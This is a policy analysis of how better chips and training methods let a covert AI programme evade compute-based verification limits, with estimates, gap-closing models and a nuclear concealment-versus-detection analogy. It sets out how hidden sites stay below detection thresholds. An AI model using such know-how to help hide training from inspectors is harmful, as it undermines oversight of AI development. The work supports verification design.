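A hidden site can do more each year without becoming easier to see, because its owner can install better chips, train with better methods and hand more of the research to AI systems. A size limit that keeps a covert programme below a dangerous capability today may therefore no longer do so in five years. Scher and Thiergart count algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification. Koopmanschap and Barten think the pace of such trends determines how long present enforcement methods will keep working, but give no estimate.

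### Better chips, cheaper chips and fewer staff

Newer chips do more computing per watt, so a site refitted with them can compute faster without drawing more power or giving off more heat. Scher and Thiergart put the improvement at about 1.6 times a year, which would give a ten-megawatt site ten times as much computing after five years. Efficiency at real sites seems to have improved more slowly. A server with H100s draws about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, while Colossus 2, with chips two or three years newer, draws 0.85 kilowatts for the same amount of computing, an improvement of roughly 1.2 times a year. Each year, the leading AI supercomputers have become about 2.5 times faster and doubled their power use, which also implies an efficiency gain well below 1.6 times.

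The cost of those supercomputers has also doubled each year, but their computing power has grown faster, so a given amount of computing has become about a fifth cheaper annually. Lower prices let more people afford a site, though they do not make it harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that enforcement becomes more expensive as the number of possible violators grows, even if inspectors can still monitor every chip they know about.

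AI systems that write code and run experiments could also replace much of a covert programme's research staff, leaving fewer people who might reveal it. Allison and Herzog (2025) raise the same concern about nuclear weapons in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. They think language models could replace experienced weapons designers, whose know-how is often unwritten. An AI programme would still need technicians, electricians and guards.

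### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Better methods probably matter more than better chips, but progress in methods is much harder to measure. Ho and colleagues compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold saving each year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rounds their range to a 2- to 6-fold saving each year.

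*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites two other results alongside this one. Erdil and Besiroglu found a similar pace for programs that classify images. The second estimate is based on the fall in the price of using open models that reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, after removing the part of the fall that comes from better hardware.

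More recent comparisons suggest faster progress. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models that took different tests on a common scale of capability. Its overall estimate is that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year, with a range from 1 to 50. It also directly compares how much computing earlier and later models needed to reach the same point on the scale. The median reduction was a factor of 10 a year, but individual results ran from 2 to 400, and the paper calls this method quite unreliable because so few models are comparable.

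MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* groups models by capability and fits a trend line to each group. The median line gives a 16-fold yearly drop in the compute needed to reach a given capability, well below the 60-fold in the title. The author expects a drop of about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% chance that the true number lies between 2 and 200.

| What the researchers compared | Yearly saving in computing | Range |
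|---|---|---|
| Language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Image classifiers | 2.5 times | 1.4 to 8 |
| Prices of open models at a fixed score, adjusted for hardware | 3.2 times | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Language models on a common capability scale | about 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Models that match an existing capability | about 20 times | 2 to 200 |

Readers gave MIRI three reasons its estimate might be too high. Developers increasingly tune their models to do well on standard tests, and test questions leak into training data. Newer models reason at length before they answer, which moves some of the computing from training to use. MIRI's author accepted the first two as real limitations but was less sure about the third, since learning to reason is itself an improvement in method.

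Every estimate based on released models can also be skewed by differences in developers' methods. It understates the speed of progress if the developers with the most computing power also have the best methods, and overstates it if smaller developers have better ones. "Methods" here covers more than algorithms, since Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also counts savings from better training data. A covert programme can quickly copy a published algorithm, but it may be unable to get the data.

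Falling prices are an especially poor guide to how much less hardware training needs. The raw price of a given capability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. Part of that fall comes from developers spending more on training to make models cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that making a model ten times cheaper to run takes between 10 and 100 times as much training. A cheap model may therefore have needed a larger training run.

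The savings from better methods also depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that at 10^16 FLOP, about 20 seconds' work for one H100, a decade of better methods may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 20. Better hardware gave a factor of 32 over ten years. For runs the size of 2023 frontier runs, better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3,360, or 2.3 per year. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents works at that larger scale, so its owner should get most of the benefit.

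The gains also arrived unevenly, which a yearly average obscures. On a logarithmic scale, 72% of the saving at 2023 sizes came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. A covert programme might get another such improvement in its first month or wait years for one.

### Matching a capability and reaching it first

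The highest estimates in the table apply to developers who are catching up. These developers can copy methods and answers that the first developer to reach a capability had to work out alone. They can also use a smaller model than the leader did and train it on more carefully chosen data.

The rate that applies to a covert programme depends on the programme's goal. In a year, 10,000 H100-equivalents can do about a quarter of the computing used to train Grok 4. If better methods cut the computing needed by a factor of 3 each year, a one-year run on that hardware could match Grok 4 after about 15 months of improvement. At MIRI's median rate, six months of improvement would be enough.

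For a capability that nobody has reached, the slower estimates are the better guide. Under a halt, a covert programme might therefore approach the legal frontier quickly, then slow sharply once it had nothing left to copy.

### How long an 80-fold gap would last

Suppose that some new capability takes 10^28 FLOP to reach with today's methods. That number is only an illustration. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents performs 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, about 80 times too little. If better chips and methods together multiply what the site can do by m each year, the gap closes after

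ln(80) / ln(m)

years. From then on, a one-year training run would be long enough.

| Yearly change | Combined gain (m) | Years until the gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| Chips improve 1.6 times, methods 3 times | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| Chips improve 1.2 times, methods 3 times | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| No new chips, methods improve 6 times | 6 | 2.4 |
| No new chips, methods improve 3 times | 3 | 4.0 |
| No new chips, methods improve 1.5 times | 1.5 | 10.8 |

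If methods improve threefold a year, cutting the programme off from new chips delays it by at most a little over a year. Slowing the improvement in methods from threefold to 1.5-fold a year delays it by almost seven more years. On these numbers, restrictions on research would delay the programme far more than restrictions on chip upgrades, though they are much harder to enforce.

A smaller hidden site takes longer to close the gap. If enforcers can hold a programme to a tenth of the size it would otherwise reach, they gain ln(10)/ln(m) years, where m is the factor by which methods improve each year. The gain is 2.1 years when methods improve threefold a year and 5.7 years when they improve 1.5-fold. Detection and limits on research therefore reinforce each other, because a given reduction in size delays a programme for longer when methods improve slowly.

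With today's methods, reaching 10^28 FLOP in a year would take about 800,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost about $25 billion at the 2025 price and fill a site nearly as large as Colossus 2. If training efficiency tripled every year, 10,000 H100-equivalents costing about $310 million could achieve the same result after four years. After ten years, sixteen would be enough, and the strictest proposal lets anyone keep that many without monitoring. The ten-year extrapolation deserves little weight, though, because a very capable model may need more memory than sixteen chips have, however efficient its training.

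The developer could start sooner and train for longer, but would then be using older methods. If a run has to keep the methods it began with, it finishes earliest when it lasts 1/ln(m) years, where m is the factor by which methods improve each year. That is 11 months if methods improve threefold a year and about two and a half years if they improve 1.5-fold. In the slower case, a run of that length would finish about nine months earlier than a one-year run started later.

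### What would survive a halt

A covert programme that could not get new chips would not benefit from hardware improvements made elsewhere, and its own chips would gradually fail. A reader of Plan A suggested a five-year lifespan, but this was a guess, and published failure rates over a chip's whole working life seem to be scarce.

Meta's training of Llama 3 gives a rough fault rate for new chips. Faults in the chips or their memory caused about half of the run's 419 unexpected interruptions. That is equivalent to about nine faults a year for every 100 chips. Many of those chips probably worked again after a reset or repair, so the rate of permanent loss should be lower. But old chips may fail more often, and a covert developer could not send faulty ones back to Nvidia.

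If methods improved threefold a year, a programme that lost 9% of its chips each year and had no spares would close the 80-fold gap in 4.4 years instead of 4.0. If methods improved 1.5-fold a year, it would take 14.1 years instead of 10.8. Chip failure is therefore a serious obstacle only for a programme that has to last a long time.

It is much less clear how far methods would keep improving. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that finding better methods itself takes computing, because researchers have to test their ideas. In its model, A is the factor by which methods multiply the value of raw computing, and E is the computing spent on experiments. Methods then improve according to

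dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where β and λ are positive. The first term means that each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. Steady exponential progress therefore requires experiments to keep growing. If E stays constant, the solution is

A(t) = A(0) × (1 + β × g × t)^(1/β)

where g is the rate of improvement at the start. Take a starting rate of threefold a year, so that g is about 1.1. If β is 0.5, an 80-fold improvement takes about 14 years. If β is 1, it takes about 72. With steady threefold growth it would take four. These values of β are only examples, but they show how much a freeze on computing could slow research even without a ban on research itself.

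The model may overestimate the slowdown because it leaves out researchers, whether human or AI, who can make progress by thinking harder about the experiments they have the hardware to run. Some important ideas also need only small tests. Google's researchers trained the larger model in their 2017 transformer paper in three and a half days on eight chips. A covert programme with thousands of chips could run many experiments of that size at once. Working out which ideas would still help in a much larger run is harder, since the gains from some methods appear only in large runs.

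People would keep what they already know after a ban on research. Published papers would remain available, and they contain many ideas that nobody has yet tried in a large run. A government could set former employees of AI companies to work in a secret laboratory, where they could use methods they remember but their employers never published. The AI systems that existed when the halt began could help them. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the effect of research bans to future work, so a slowdown to 1.5 times a year is an assumption, not an estimate of what a ban would achieve.

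A halt would also not, by itself, stop gaming and office computers from improving. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude these computers from their analysis and note that low-communication training may make them more useful to a violator. If ordinary chips kept improving, a developer cut off from specialised AI chips might eventually be able to use them instead, and no register would cover them.

### Whether detection can keep pace

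Detection tools are also improving. Allison and Herzog describe commercial satellites that photograph the ground in detail every day, and software that looks for suspicious patterns in trade, shipping and financial records. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests already uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes. Early attempts to combine thermal images with automated analysis look promising, but disguise still makes it hard for software to find a site on its own.

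Other tools would help inspectors question people and check known chips. Suggestions for further work on *Plan A* prioritise lie detectors and ways of auditing AI systems without exposing private data. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that could sit beside an AI chip and control what the chip does. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. The processor would make declared hardware harder to misuse, but it would not reveal a hidden site.

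Allison and Herzog have built a simple model of the race between technologies that help a state hide a nuclear weapons programme and those that help others find it. They give each side a score and subtract one from the other. Detection starts ahead, 50 points to 20. Concealment technologies then improve smoothly towards a ceiling of 120, because commercial demand drives them. Detection improves in jumps, because governments tend to invest after a crisis. For example, the discovery of Iraq's programme in 1991 led to broader inspection rights, and the exposure of A. Q. Khan's smuggling network led to better analysis of trade data.

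In the ordinary case, detection gains 5 points in the third year and 4 in the seventh. In a crash programme, it gains 12, 10 and 10 points in the first, third and sixth years, and small advantages also matter more. The table shows the expected number of undetected attempts to build a weapon over ten years.

| Initial doubling time of technologies that help concealment | Ordinary investment in detection | Crash programme |
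|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 |

These results depend almost entirely on how many years concealment is ahead of detection. The model assumes a 5% chance each year that some state makes an attempt, and at least a 10% chance that searchers find it. Each year with concealment well ahead therefore adds about 0.045 to the expected number of undetected attempts. In the fastest case, concealment moves ahead after about 13 months, and the crash programme delays this by only about four months.

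Allison and Herzog also consider what happens if more states try because detection is weak. In the fastest case, the expected number of undetected attempts rises to 1.44 with ordinary investment and 0.90 with the crash programme. They conclude that governments facing change this fast would gain more from controlling the technology, or from reducing states' reasons to want a weapon, than from buying better detectors. They find that early investment works well when change is slower. When concealment is improving quickly, bringing an advance in detection forward by two years reduces the risk more than doubling the size of the advance.

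The scores are invented, and Allison and Herzog present the model as an aid to thinking, not a forecast. At least one of their checks also looks wrong. They report that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% halves the risk in the fastest cases, but under their own formula this change could cut it by only about 6%.

The point about timing seems likely to apply to AI. Methods that improve threefold a year double in efficiency every seven and a half months, which is close to the fastest case. Methods that improve 1.5-fold a year double in efficiency about every 20 months, which is nearer to the middle case, in which the crash programme halves the risk. The comparison is loose, because doubling efficiency does not make a programme twice as hard to find, but it suggests that better sensors would be a poor substitute for slower research. However, detection of AI sites may advance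 more steadily than the model assumes, because public tracking of AI data centres has improved quickly without a crisis to prompt it.

Nuclear inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium because making the material usually takes a large plant, while the final work on a bomb can take place in a small laboratory. The same logic favours tracking chips instead of buildings. But physics sets a minimum on the material a bomb needs, whereas the number of chips needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, so a register that missed 10,000 chips might be good enough one year and not the next. Koopmanschap and Barten say it is an open question whether new methods could detect much smaller sites than searchers can find now.

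### Lower ceilings or more monitored computing

One response to these trends is to keep lowering the ceilings. If methods improve threefold a year, a ceiling has to fall tenfold about every two years to cover the same capability. In just over four years, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to 10^22, the level below which the draft by Scher and colleagues leaves training unrestricted. The 16-chip rule would lose its margin sooner, because after 18 months of such progress sixteen H100s could do in a year what takes 10^24 FLOP today. Since searchers cannot find sites anywhere near that small, lower ceilings work only if something also slows the research, which is the argument for the draft's research restrictions.

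In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one reader argued for going further and making it a crime to pass advanced AI knowledge to anyone without a security clearance. Under this proposal, American and Chinese officials would also be stationed in each other's laboratories. Governments have long restricted what experts may publish about military radar and nuclear weapons. The reader noted that many of the advances behind today's AI spread because companies shared them freely. Google, for example, published the transformer.

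People who replied to the reader pointed out drawbacks. If only the American and Chinese governments learned of a very efficient method, each could use it in secret, and they are the two governments best able to hide a programme. Secrecy would also make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI systems were. Another participant doubted that regulators could tell a harmless improvement from a dangerous one quickly enough, and guessed that they would slow progress by no more than half. At half the pace, the yearly improvement would be about 1.7 times instead of 3, and the 80-fold gap would close in eight years.

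The opposite response is to let monitored computing grow so that hidden programmes become small by comparison. The AI Futures Project's Plan A takes this approach, which is one reason it favours larger training runs over new methods. If the lawful stock of chips grew 2.1-fold a year and the hidden stock did not grow, the hidden share would shrink about 40-fold in five years. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

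A covert programme can still become more capable as methods improve, even when lawful computing grows. The hidden share may also shrink more slowly than planned, because smugglers who divert a fixed percentage of production get more chips each year as production grows. Another reader noticed that suppressing new methods while building more data centres would make an overlooked breakthrough more powerful when somebody found it. The project team thinks such leaps are rare, but *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert programmes and remain substantially uncertain.

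Plan A is meant to be temporary. *Introducing Plan A* warns that if the kind of equipment a university owns could train a dangerous system, no agreement could rely on verification, because anyone might be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. It predicts that cheap measures would slow the fall in hardware requirements, but that stopping it could require authoritarian methods or a general economic slowdown. It favours using the time for AI safety research and finishing within a decade or two.

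Some participants in the discussion would rather restrict the supply of computing and let research slow down as a result. Chips and the machines that make them are physical objects, which governments can control more easily than ideas. A contributor to the scenario guessed that heavy restrictions on supply could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, even if governments left research alone. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* gives this view some support, because in its model methods improve more slowly when experiments stop growing.

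The AI Futures Project's main reservation is that 100,000 hidden chips would matter more once governments had dismantled lawful computing. Here the Project assumes that the covert programme's methods would improve 10-fold to 100-fold over ten years, which is only about 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold a year. In the illustration above, a programme with 100,000 H100-equivalents starts with a gap of about 8-fold, which it would close in 4.5 to 9 years at those rates. A programme with 10,000 would take 9.5 to 19 years. Dismantling lawful computing therefore looks much safer if searchers can hold a hidden programme to 10,000. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that searchers could do this against a state that was trying hard to hide.
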